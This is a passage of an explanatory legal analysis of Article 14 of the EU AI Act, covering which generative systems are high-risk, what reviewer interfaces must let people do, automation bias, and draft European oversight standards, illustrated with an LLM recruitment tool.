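# Human oversight interfaces for generative AI under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

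## Which generative systems Article 14 covers, and from when

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021, and the final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The law sorts AI systems into four risk levels, listed on the European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*: unacceptable (banned), high, limited, and minimal or no risk. High-risk systems face the strictest product requirements.

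Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. When a system generates text or takes actions, people mostly oversee it through a human oversight interface, which is software that queues outputs for review, provides buttons for dealing with each one, and logs who did what. Some of these interfaces let a person catch and correct a faulty output, while others do little more than record that a person was present, and the two kinds can look much the same from the outside.

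### A recruitment system as the running example

Suppose a software company sells employers a recruitment system that runs on a large language model. The system reads an applicant's CV alongside the job description, writes an assessment a few paragraphs long, and recommends whether to interview the applicant. A reviewer in the employer's HR department reads the assessment and decides what to do with it before it goes to the hiring manager. The reviewer checks for fairly mundane faults, such as leaving out a qualification that is plainly in the CV or marking someone down for a career break that has nothing to do with the job.

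The reviewer has five basic actions:

- Blocking stops the output, so that the hiring manager never receives it.
- Regenerating discards the output and has the system write a new one, with or without changed instructions.
- Flagging marks the output as doubtful for someone's attention, and on its own neither alters the text nor holds it back.
- Modifying means editing the output and releasing the edited version.
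- Escalating hands the decision to a person with more authority or expertise.

These are product designers' terms. The Act has no such list.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways for an AI system to be classed as high-risk. One is based on product safety and covers any AI system that is, or is a safety component of, a product that falls under an EU product law listed in Annex I and needs a conformity assessment by an outside body.

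Few text generators are likely to fall under Article 14 that way, and fewer since the summer of 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act so that AI used solely for user assistance, convenience and similar non-safety purposes no longer counts as a safety component. A chat assistant that explains a device's settings would therefore fall outside Article 14, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The regulation also stopped Article 14 from applying directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

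The other route matters far more here. Annex III lists particular uses of AI in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

A system is high-risk if its intended purpose includes one of the listed uses. The list is exhaustive, so a risky use that is not on it does not count. The intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Classification does not depend on the underlying technology, so the same language model can be used in both high-risk and harmless products.

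Much of the detail on which systems count as high-risk comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, and *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a blog post by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. No final version seems to have come out by early December, so the examples below could still change.

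### Which text generators fall inside

Article 14 clearly covers the recruitment system. Annex III includes AI for recruiting or selecting people, including evaluating candidates, and the European Commission takes "evaluate" to mean any assessment of a candidate's suitability, merit or potential, including qualitative judgements. The system only has to influence the hiring decision appreciably, not make it, and a written assessment with an interview recommendation almost certainly has that influence.

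A system that proposes grades counting towards a final result is high-risk, while one that gives students feedback as they learn is not. But a feedback tool can become high-risk through the way it is used. The Commission gives the example of a learning assistant that writes progress reports at the end of each unit, which is high-risk if the teacher draws on those reports to set final grades. Annex III also covers systems that evaluate whether a person qualifies for essential public benefits, and systems that help judges research facts and law or apply the law to a case.

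The contrasts in the table follow the Commission's draft. "Outside" means that the system's purpose is not one of the listed uses. "Exempt" means that the purpose is listed, but the system plays too small a part in the decision to matter.

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Scores applicants' answers and ranks the applicants for interview | Helps a candidate tailor a CV to a vacancy (outside); sends personalised acknowledgements of applications (exempt) |
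| University admissions | Evaluates applications and recommends an outcome | Answers general questions about entry requirements (outside) |
| Coursework and exams | Proposes grades that count towards a final result | Corrects a student's pronunciation, with no effect on grades (outside) |
| Public benefits | Recommends a decision on a person's claim | Points the official to the relevant law and internal guidance (may be exempt) |

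An ordinary drafting tool is usually not high-risk, but a small change in function can make it so. A tool that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications is exempt. If the tool instead works out the necessary qualifications from a rough description of the post, the Commission would class it as high-risk, because it then helps decide who can apply.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose chatbot would be high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost everything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, because those uses would count as part of its intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing contradicts it. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes this as in effect a presumption against broadly marketed systems, and notes that many providers advertise uses in recruitment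 and legal research. If this passage survives into the final guidelines, even providers of chatbots that seem clearly outside the high-risk category may need quite careful documentation to keep them there.

### A human reviewer does not take a system out

According to the Commission's draft, the system is still high-risk even though the HR reviewer has the last word on every assessment. Human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" because Annex III classifies systems by purpose, and adding a reviewer does not change what the system is for. The law requires human oversight because a system is high-risk, so that oversight can't also be a reason to exempt it. The legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) summarises the position as no human-in-the-loop exemption.

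The division of work between person and machine does matter in one place. Article 6(3), which the Commission calls the filter, lets a provider exempt a system with a listed use if the system meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects departures from past patterns of decisions, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
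- It performs a task preparatory to an assessment.

The Commission wants all four to be read narrowly. Under that reading, a system that makes a specific recommendation on a case does not count as preparatory, no matter who signs off on the recommendation. The filter is also unavailable to any system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like their abilities or likely behaviour.

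The recruitment system fails the filter on both counts because it makes recommendations and profiles candidates. A system may be exempt if it refines a judgement a person has already made, but not if it produces the judgement for a person to refine. Data Protection Report cites a Commission example from a neighbouring category, a tool that refines promotion evaluations managers have already drafted and flags potentially biased wording. That tool can use the filter. A provider that relies on the filter must still document its assessment and register the system in an EU database.

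Some of the Commission's examples show why it gives little weight to the presence of a human reviewer. In one, recruiters can review and override a tool's rankings of candidates, but the rankings remain a primary input to the decision. In another, a background-checking tool labels applicants as low, medium or high risk. Human review is formally part of the process, but employers may reject the "high risk" applicants before anyone opens their files. The Commission offers no data to show that reviewers and employers behave this way. The assumption is plausible, and experiments and records from real deployments can test it.

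A provider cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting a product into modules. If one module extracts facts from the CV, a second drafts the assessment and a third turns it into a recommendation, the Commission would classify the combination as a single system. The fact-extracting module might be exempt on its own, but it loses the exemption once the combined output materially influences a decision about a person. The Commission applies the same principle to agentic systems, in which several AI components act in linked steps towards a high-risk purpose.

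### Who counts as provider and who as deployer

The Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. In the running example, the software company is the provider and must assess the system's conformity with the Act before sale. The employer is the deployer and must assign competent people to oversee the system and tell applicants that AI is involved.

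The company that trained the underlying language model is neither the provider nor the deployer of the recruitment system. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model and sells it under its own name is the provider of that product.

An employer can unintentionally become a provider under Article 25. This happens if it changes the intended purpose of an AI system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. It also happens if the employer puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market or substantially modifies one. On Data Protection Report's strict reading, an organisation can become the provider by using an off-the-shelf generative tool for a high-risk purpose or by setting up an agent to sift CVs. An HR department that prompts a chatbot to do this work could then have to meet all of Article 14's requirements for providers. It is less clear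 how much configuration it takes to change a system's purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

The new provider probably lacks information it needs, such as where the system tends to go wrong. The amended Article 25 therefore requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An employer that does so anyway may have to design a review process without knowing which errors to expect.

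### When the obligations start

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. Article 14 was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2027. Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the recruitment system, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The European Parliament and Council attribute the postponement to late technical standards and guidance, and to delays in setting up national authorities.

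If a high-risk system is on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act's requirements apply to it only once its design changes significantly. (The draft guidelines still give the old cut-off of 2 August 2026, but the regulation ties it to the new dates.) The date of the first sale counts for every later unit of the same type and model. A recruitment system first sold in November 2027 could thus stay on sale to private employers for years without meeting Article 14, provided its design did not change significantly. Parliament and Council do not specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. The answer matters a good deal for generative systems, because products that run on language models seldom go long without changing.

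Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. A benefits office that already has a system in service when the rules begin to apply therefore has until August 2030 or the first significant redesign, whichever comes sooner. A system that reaches the market after 2 December 2027 must comply from the start.

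## What Article 14 requires, and which reviewer actions meet it

The Digital Omnibus postponed Article 14 but did not change its wording, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows. The article's five paragraphs set out what people must be able to do with a high-risk system, but hardly mention the screens, queues and buttons they would use to do it. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 deal only with classification, so they don't add this detail. The Commission plans separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements.

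### What the provider must build

Paragraph 1 requires systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them, including with "appropriate human-machine interface tools". The review screen is therefore part of the product that must comply. The word "effectively" also seems to rule out an interface on which a reviewer could not realistically catch a fault, such as one that shows the assessment without the CV it is based on.

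The overseers must be natural persons. Krzysztof Wojdyło of the Polish law firm Wardyński & Partners writes in In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* that software can help them as long as a person remains aware of how the system is operating. On that reading, a second model could highlight statements in an assessment that have no basis in the CV, but it could not replace the reviewer.

Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Paragraph 2 covers both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The text from Osborne Clarke defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a hiring manager might reuse an assessment written for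 one vacancy to reject the same person for another. The HR reviewer would never see this, so the provider may need to guard against it in another way, perhaps by marking each assessment with its vacancy.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the recruitment system, a block button is a built-in measure, while the employer would have to set a limit on how many assessments one person reviews in a day. The provider must work out both kinds before the product goes on sale, so it can't leave customers to design the oversight themselves.

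The Act's recitals explain its purpose and guide its interpretation, but they do not create obligations of their own. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 73*, oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee that the system has built-in constraints it cannot override and that it responds to its human operator. This matters most for systems that take actions. For instance, if the recruitment system can email hiring managers itself, it should be unable to send an assessment that the reviewer has blocked. The recital also calls for mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene", which suggests that the interface should draw attention to doubtful outputs as well as provide controls for dealing with them.

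### The five abilities

Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do:

- **(a) Understand and monitor.** They must understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies. A reviewer who reads assessments one at a time could easily miss that the system has started marking down career breaks across the board, so this probably requires some view of the overall pattern.
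- **(b) Remain aware of automation bias.** This is the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.
- **(c) Interpret the output correctly.** A reviewer needs to know, for example, whether "strong candidate" means strong against the job description or strong compared with the other applicants.
- **(d) Reject the output.** They must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse what it produces.
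- **(e) Intervene or stop.** They must be able to intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The provider must enable all this, but it is not in breach merely because a reviewer has a working block button and never presses it.

The list applies "as appropriate and proportionate", which Wojdyło, writing in In Principle, takes to mean that the intensity of oversight can vary. People might check a system that poses small risks periodically and watch a highly autonomous one constantly. But Wojdyło warns providers against using the phrase to drop a measure altogether. People must be able to exercise actual oversight of any system, stop it, and prevent or reverse its undesirable effects. Some systems built to process huge numbers of cases quickly may have to run more slowly as a result.

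### Double verification for biometric matches

Paragraph 5 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in camera footage against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

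Few text generators will ever fall under this paragraph, but it is the only place where Article 14 expressly makes human confirmation a condition of acting on an output. It also shows how hard it is to make such a rule guarantee real checking. Under the recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the two people may come from different organisations, one of them may be the system's operator, and it could be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically. Neither the paragraph nor the recital sets a method or a minimum time for a check, so the log entries might look much the same whether the two people made careful comparisons or just clicked quickly.

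### What the deployer owes

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not define these terms. In the running example, competence presumably includes knowing the hiring criteria and the basics of discrimination law, and support includes enough time to read the CV. A reviewer could easily lack authority even when the software has a button to block assessments. For example, a junior HR officer who has to justify every block to an impatient hiring manager may not be able to use the button in practice.

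Deployers may decide how to organise their own staff and resources when they implement the provider's oversight measures. They must monitor the system and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

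An employer must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. The definition of a serious incident reproduced by Osborne Clarke includes breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a series of discriminatory rejections could well count. The employer therefore needs a way for reviewers to report doubts about individual assessments to someone who can suspend the whole system.

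The Act never explicitly states that deployers must oversee their high-risk systems. Read literally, Article 26(2) specifies who should do the overseeing but doesn't clearly require that anyone do it. Wojdyło, in In Principle, calls this an essential defect but concludes that the duty exists anyway. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires those instructions to describe the oversight measures. Article 27 also requires certain deployers to describe how they implement oversight in their fundamental rights impact assessments, which would make little sense if oversight were optional. The reasoning is convincing, although the argument from the instructions is weaker if a careless provider leaves oversight out of them.

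### Penalties

Providers who breach Article 14 face fines through Article 16, which obliges them to make their systems comply with the high-risk requirements. Deployers face fines for breaching Article 26. The maximum for both is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. For small and medium-sized enterprises the lower figure applies, and the Digital Omnibus extended this to small mid-caps, the next size up. A software company with a turnover of €100 million would therefore face a maximum of €3 million if it qualifies as a small mid-cap and €15 million if it does not.

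Each member state decides how far it will fine its own public authorities. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, EU institutions face fines of up to €750,000 for this kind of breach. In setting a fine, authorities consider, among other things, whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, whether it reported the problem itself, and what technical and organisational measures it had taken. A company that had tested whether its reviewers catch errors could cite those tests at this stage. National authorities can also order a non-compliant system to be taken off the market if it presents a risk, which could be worse than the fine for a small software company.

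### The five reviewer actions against the legal verbs

Points (d) and (e) of paragraph 4 name five actions that an interface has to support: disregard, override, reverse, intervene and interrupt (by means of a stop button). The Act defines none of them. In the ordinary senses of the words, overriding an output means replacing it with a person's own decision, and reversing it means undoing it after it has taken effect. The actions in (d) mostly concern a single output, while those in (e) concern the operation of the system as a whole. Some of the usual reviewer actions match these requirements better than others.

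| Action | Disregard | Override | Reverse | Intervene | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Yes | Only if a person then decides | No | Arguable | No |
| Regenerate | Rejected draft only | No | No | Arguable, if the instructions change | No |
| Flag | No | No | No | No | No |
| Modify | In part | Yes, if the edit reaches the recommendation | No | No | No |
| Escalate | If someone with authority acts | If someone with authority acts | No | No | No |

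A reviewer who blocks an output clearly disregards it, but does not override it until a person makes a decision to replace it. If the assessment just disappears, the applicant may never get an interview. A block button therefore needs to lead to a manual assessment, which would also let the reviewer decide not to use the system for that applicant. The system still processes the next CV as before, so it is debatable whether blocking counts as an intervention.

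A reviewer who regenerates an assessment rejects one draft but does not override the system, and must check the new text from scratch. Changing the instructions first, for instance by telling the system to ignore career breaks, looks more like intervening in its operation, at least if the change carries over to other applicants. There is also a danger that a reviewer keeps regenerating until the system produces an assessment that is easy to approve.

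Flagging an output doesn't stop anyone from using it. The hiring manager can read the flagged assessment and reject the applicant before anyone looks into the reviewer's doubts. Flags still help detect anomalies under point (a), and repeated flags about the same fault could give the employer reason to suspend the system under Article 26. Some products also hold back an output once a reviewer flags it, and that hold meets the requirement because it temporarily blocks the output.

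Modifying comes closest to overriding, but whether it counts as an override depends on what the reviewer can edit. If the interface lets the reviewer correct the paragraphs of the assessment but not the recommendation beneath them, the reviewer can add the missing qualification, but the hiring manager will still see "do not interview". The edit counts as an override only if the reviewer can also change the recommendation and the hiring manager receives the edited version instead of the original.

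Escalation only works if the person who receives the case acts on it and has the authority to reject the output. The system should hold the output until that person acts. If it releases the assessment automatically when nobody replies by a deadline, escalating has the same effect as flagging.

### Reversing and stopping

None of the five actions reverses a released output or halts the system. Whether the lack of a reverse function is a legal problem depends partly on the word "or" in "disregard, override or reverse". Wojdyło, in In Principle, favours the reading that a provider can comply either by letting people undo outputs or by letting them decide against using the system before any effect occurs. If every system had to allow its outputs to be reversed, disregarded or overridden after the fact, the Act would in effect ban high-risk systems with irreversible outputs. Wojdyło considers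 that too strict, because some medical devices and critical infrastructure systems produce such outputs.

If an output is irreversible, a person must be able to examine every case before it takes effect. Wojdyło's example is a system that monitors several thousand students during an exam and removes those it flags for suspected cheating. A removed student can't sit the exam again, so the overseer must learn of each proposed removal beforehand and have enough time to investigate it. If outputs are reversible, it may be enough to review selected ones afterwards, such as those that people challenge, preferably with periodic checks of others.

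On this reading, the reviewer actions the recruitment system needs depend on its routing rule, which determines whether an output goes to a reviewer or is released unreviewed. If every assessment waits for review, blocking and modifying may be enough for point (d). If some go straight to the hiring manager, the employer needs a way to reverse them. The manager may already have read the assessment and rejected the applicant, so deleting the file would not be enough. Someone would have to withdraw the assessment, tell the manager why, and reopen the application. Even this may be too late if another candidate already has the job.

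The ability to stop the system is harder to omit. Point (e) requires a halt in a safe state, meaning that stopping the system causes no further harm. For a text generator, this depends less on the model than on the process around it. If an employer stops the recruitment system halfway through 300 applications, and other software rejects every applicant who has no assessment by the deadline, the system has not stopped in a safe state. A better design would freeze unreleased assessments, suspend the deadline and pass the remaining CVs to HR staff.

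The stop function need not be on the reviewer's own screen. Article 14 gives these abilities to the people assigned to oversight, who may divide the work, so an HR manager could stop the system from an administrator's console. A review tool with only the five actions is therefore not unlawful in itself, but the system as a whole would be hard to defend if none of its overseers could stop it.

### Whether approving every output is oversight

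Many review tools release nothing until a person clicks "approve". Some scholars doubt that this is oversight at all, although it looks like the strictest kind of human control. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort human involvement by its causal role. A person is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is "on the loop" if the process produces outputs by default, but the person can prevent, modify or override them, or change the process itself. They call the first a gate and the second a switch.

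A small change of settings turns a gate into a switch, or the reverse, and the screen might look the same in both cases. The HR reviewer is a gate if the recruitment system holds each assessment until they approve it, and a switch if the system releases each assessment after 24 hours unless they object.

Baum and Laux treat oversight as a special case of the switch. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor operations consciously and intervene where necessary, so as to reduce the system's risks substantially. Someone who must click "approve" each time is a necessary part of the process, but is not overseeing it if they click without genuine judgement. Baum and Laux also see a conflict of roles. A reviewer whose approval keeps the process moving, such as the HR reviewer with a queue to clear, is part of that process and may lack the critical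 distance that an overseer needs.

The text of the Act does not fully support such a sharp division. Article 14, headed "Human oversight", includes a gate in paragraph 5, which forbids any action on a biometric match until two people confirm it. In Principle points out that the 2019 ethics guidelines from the Commission's expert group, which influenced the Act, also list human-in-the-loop control as one of three models of oversight. Baum and Laux say they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms. The gate also has one practical advantage over a timed release, because it holds back all outputs when the reviewer is off sick instead of letting them through.

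Still, Baum and Laux are right that approval is not enough. Points (a) and (e) of paragraph 4 concern the operation of the system, and a person who approves outputs one by one may be unable to see or control that operation. Approvals are also poor evidence of oversight, because a careless reviewer leaves as many clicks as a careful one, while a supervisor who watches closely and rightly does not intervene may leave no record. Baum and Laux accept that the same person may have to both approve outputs and oversee the system. They suggest adding an independent overseer who looks at overall patterns or compliance, and designing the interface to show where the reviewer's judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

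They contrast Article 14 with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" of personal data. Lawyers widely read that phrase as requiring a person in the decision chain. A perfunctory approval could satisfy that wording, whereas Article 14 requires effective oversight. A well-designed switch that lets a person intervene under Article 14 might therefore protect people better than the human approval step that Article 22 appears to require.

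The case law makes this contrast less clear. In *SCHUFA*, a judgment on a German company's credit scores, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether the final loan decision rested decisively on the automated score, even if a person had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, conclude that a company can meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. This could happen with the recruitment system if HR reviewers routinely accept its recommendations with little scrutiny and hiring managers routinely follow them. The employer would then need one of the GDPR's exceptions, which cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's consent.

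### What "awareness" of automation bias requires

Point (b) of paragraph 4 names automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, this makes Article 14 the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found little in the Act's drafting history to explain why it names only this one. Article 14 also does not explain how a provider should enable a reviewer "to remain aware" of automation bias.

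Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because paragraph 1 requires oversight to be effective, a provider must take measures that actually make automation bias less likely. Otherwise the requirement would be meaningless. They see a considerable risk that providers will take the easiest option and only post a notice about the bias, such as a paragraph in the manual or a banner above the review queue.

This reading stretches the text, which mentions awareness but not results. But the word "remain" gives it some support, because a reviewer who reads a warning once, during training, is unlikely to still be aware of it by the two-hundredth assessment.

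Laux and Ruschemeier point to attempts to reduce implicit racial and gender bias, mainly in American courts, as possible models. These include prompts in the work interface that remind people of their own fallibility, a slower pace, simpler tasks, and records that can reveal a pattern over many decisions. Automation bias works differently, since psychologists understand it mainly as a problem of attention. Tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, accountability and the way the interface presents information all seem to contribute.

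The provider designs the interface and writes the instructions, but the employer decides how many assessments each reviewer gets and how much training they have. Yet Article 14 places the duty to enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias on the provider alone. Laux and Ruschemeier would extend this duty to deployers, so far as they control the causes of the bias, by reading "competence, training" and "support" in Article 26 together with Article 14. They describe this reading only as possible and plausible.

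A provider could also warn reviewers too often. If the recruitment system attaches a warning to every assessment, reviewers may start rejecting sound ones, which harms the employer and the applicants whose assessments were right. The Act names no bias toward rejecting sound output, such as algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this omission may reflect a choice to protect human autonomy and accept some human error as a result.

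A breach would be difficult to prove, because awareness is a state of mind and one bad approval is rarely enough to show that automation bias caused it. Re-running the review as an experiment would probably cost too much in most cases. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the reviewers knew about the bias and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention.

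Even then, the experts might not agree on the right decision. Suppose a provider's fairness threshold requires each group's interview rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the system selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the threshold, but a reviewer could reasonably regard a difference of one person as fair. EU discrimination law does not bind the reviewer to the provider's threshold, and courts have tended to rely more on context than on statistics. So it may be impossible to tell whether a reviewer who approved the list was biased towards the system or disagreed with the threshold.

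These problems of proof probably favour the weaker reading in practice, because an authority can easily check whether a notice exists but has much more difficulty showing that it failed to work. Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standards, the European technical standards that will support the Act, to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence on what reduces bias. Testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias would be the most rigorous option, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to require something so expensive.

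## What the draft European standards and regulators' guidance add

Article 14 does not specify how quickly a reviewer must be able to act or how many assessments one person can reasonably check. Technical standards are supposed to supply this sort of detail. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a recognised European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has assessed the standard and published a reference to it in the Official Journal, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. The Commission described this presumption of conformity to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, when it had not yet published a reference to any standard for the AI Act.

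### The draft standard on human oversight

Two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the AI Act's standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. One draft, prEN 18229-1, originally covered human oversight, logging and transparency. It still covered all three in February 2026, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The committee has since moved human oversight into a separate draft, prEN 18229-3.

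The German standards body, DIN, released the new draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to the entry for its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). National standards bodies vote on a draft at this stage, called the public enquiry. A second, formal vote would normally follow, but CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to let JTC 21 skip it if the enquiry vote is positive, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). They took such measures to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, 2025).

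That looks optimistic. The committee's draft on quality management failed its enquiry vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC. No result for the oversight draft seems to have been published by early December 2026. Even if that draft passed, the committee still has to deal with the comments, and the Commission has to assess the standard and cite it, before any provider can rely on it.

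DIN sells the draft from €105.20 and offers only the contents page for free. There seems to be no public account of the text. The other free source is a short statement of scope in *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the British standards body BSI. It describes the draft as a mixture of requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Everything below about the draft's content therefore comes from its headings, which show what subjects the clauses cover but not what they require or how strictly.

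### What the headings show

The contents page from DIN lists three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. If these terms have their ordinary meanings, retrospective review would include an HR manager reading a sample of last week's assessments. Alert-triggered intervention would include a reviewer stepping in when the software flags a mismatch between an assessment and the CV, and continuous monitoring would include someone watching interview rates on a live dashboard.

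The draft has no heading for the arrangement in the running example, where every assessment waits until a reviewer approves it. It might count as retrospective review, since the reviewer is looking at an output that already exists. Or it might not count as an oversight measure at all, which would fit Baum and Laux's argument that approving each output is part of the process and not oversight of it. A provider whose product has little more than an approve button would need to find out which reading applies.

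Several clauses deal with practical problems that Article 14 doesn't mention. One, on the "reaction timeframe", could require the provider to compare how quickly reviewers act with how quickly the system's output is used. For example, a reverse button is of little use if hiring managers usually open an assessment within ten minutes of its release and reviewers don't use the button until the next morning. Another clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. It is unclear from the heading whether the provider must then slow the system down, build in automatic limits, or just review the results later. These options would give applicants very different levels of protection.

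Another clause covers "overload and conflict". Overload presumably means that a reviewer has more outputs or alerts than they can handle. Conflict is less clear, and could mean contradictory alerts, disagreement between reviewers, or a reviewer's competing duties.

The draft has separate functional requirements for disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it, and bringing the system to a safe state. This matters for the dispute over the word "or" in "disregard, override or reverse". Separate requirements might mean that a system needs all three functions, but the general clause before them could equally let the provider choose. The draft has no heading for intervening in the system's operation, which Article 14 lists alongside the stop button, or for blocking, regenerating, flagging, modifying or escalating. A company would therefore still have to work out which of its buttons performs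 which legal function. The definitions section may help, since it has about two pages on terms related to oversight.

The draft has one subclause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. The testing subclause is mildly surprising, because Laux and Ruschemeier expected standards bodies to be reluctant to require such tests because of their cost. But the two subclauses together fill less than a page, so they are unlikely to include a detailed test protocol and may only recommend testing.

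The draft's roughly two pages of rules on remote biometric identification include a heading on technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs, which suggests that the software must hold back a match until people have checked it. Another heading refers to mechanisms that keep the reviewers independent of each other. An obvious way to do this would be to hide the first reviewer's verdict until the second has decided. These rules could make it considerably harder for reviewers to satisfy the two-person rule by approving a match without properly checking it.

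A final group of clauses sets conditions for the provider to leave measures to the deployer, and includes "limitations on residual risk". If that phrase means a cap on how much risk the provider may pass on, a software company couldn't meet the human oversight requirement by selling a text generator with only an instruction to check everything carefully.

### What a harmonised standard cannot require

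The European Commission plans to assess the finished standards against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Requirements must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests must be reproducible. A clause that merely tells providers to give reviewers "sufficient" time should do poorly on both criteria. In February 2025 the Commission checked all existing drafts against the same criteria and found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

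Two other criteria limit the oversight standard. A standard should avoid interpreting the law, so the drafters may have to leave the meaning of that "or" unresolved. Its requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. This seriously restricts a standard on human oversight, because a well-designed interface achieves little if the person using it is untrained or has 400 assessments to review by Friday. The clause on overload could perhaps require the provider to display the backlog or state a maximum workload in the instructions, but it could hardly require the employer to hire a second reviewer, which is a matter for Article 26.

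Under Article 41, the Commission can write "common specifications" to substitute for missing or inadequate standards. In February 2026 it was not planning to, but it would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. It also said it could issue guidance to make up for the delay. As of its May draft on classification, it had issued none on what makes an oversight interface adequate.

### The international guidance

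The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are drafting ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). According to its entry, the document covers human control and monitoring of AI systems throughout their life cycle and is meant for all types of organisation. It extends an earlier specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. A 12-week ballot on the draft opened on 24 November 2025, and ETUC gives 19 February 2026 as the closing date. No later status seems to be public.

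It is for all types of organisation, so an employer might find advice in it on organising reviewers, which the European draft can't offer as requirements. But it contains only guidance, and it would not give a presumption of conformity unless it became a European standard that the Commission cited. The Commission has already turned down ISO/IEC 42001, a well-known international standard on AI management systems, for that role. It judged the standard unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement, partly because the standard and the Act use "risk" in different senses.

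### The Spanish guide

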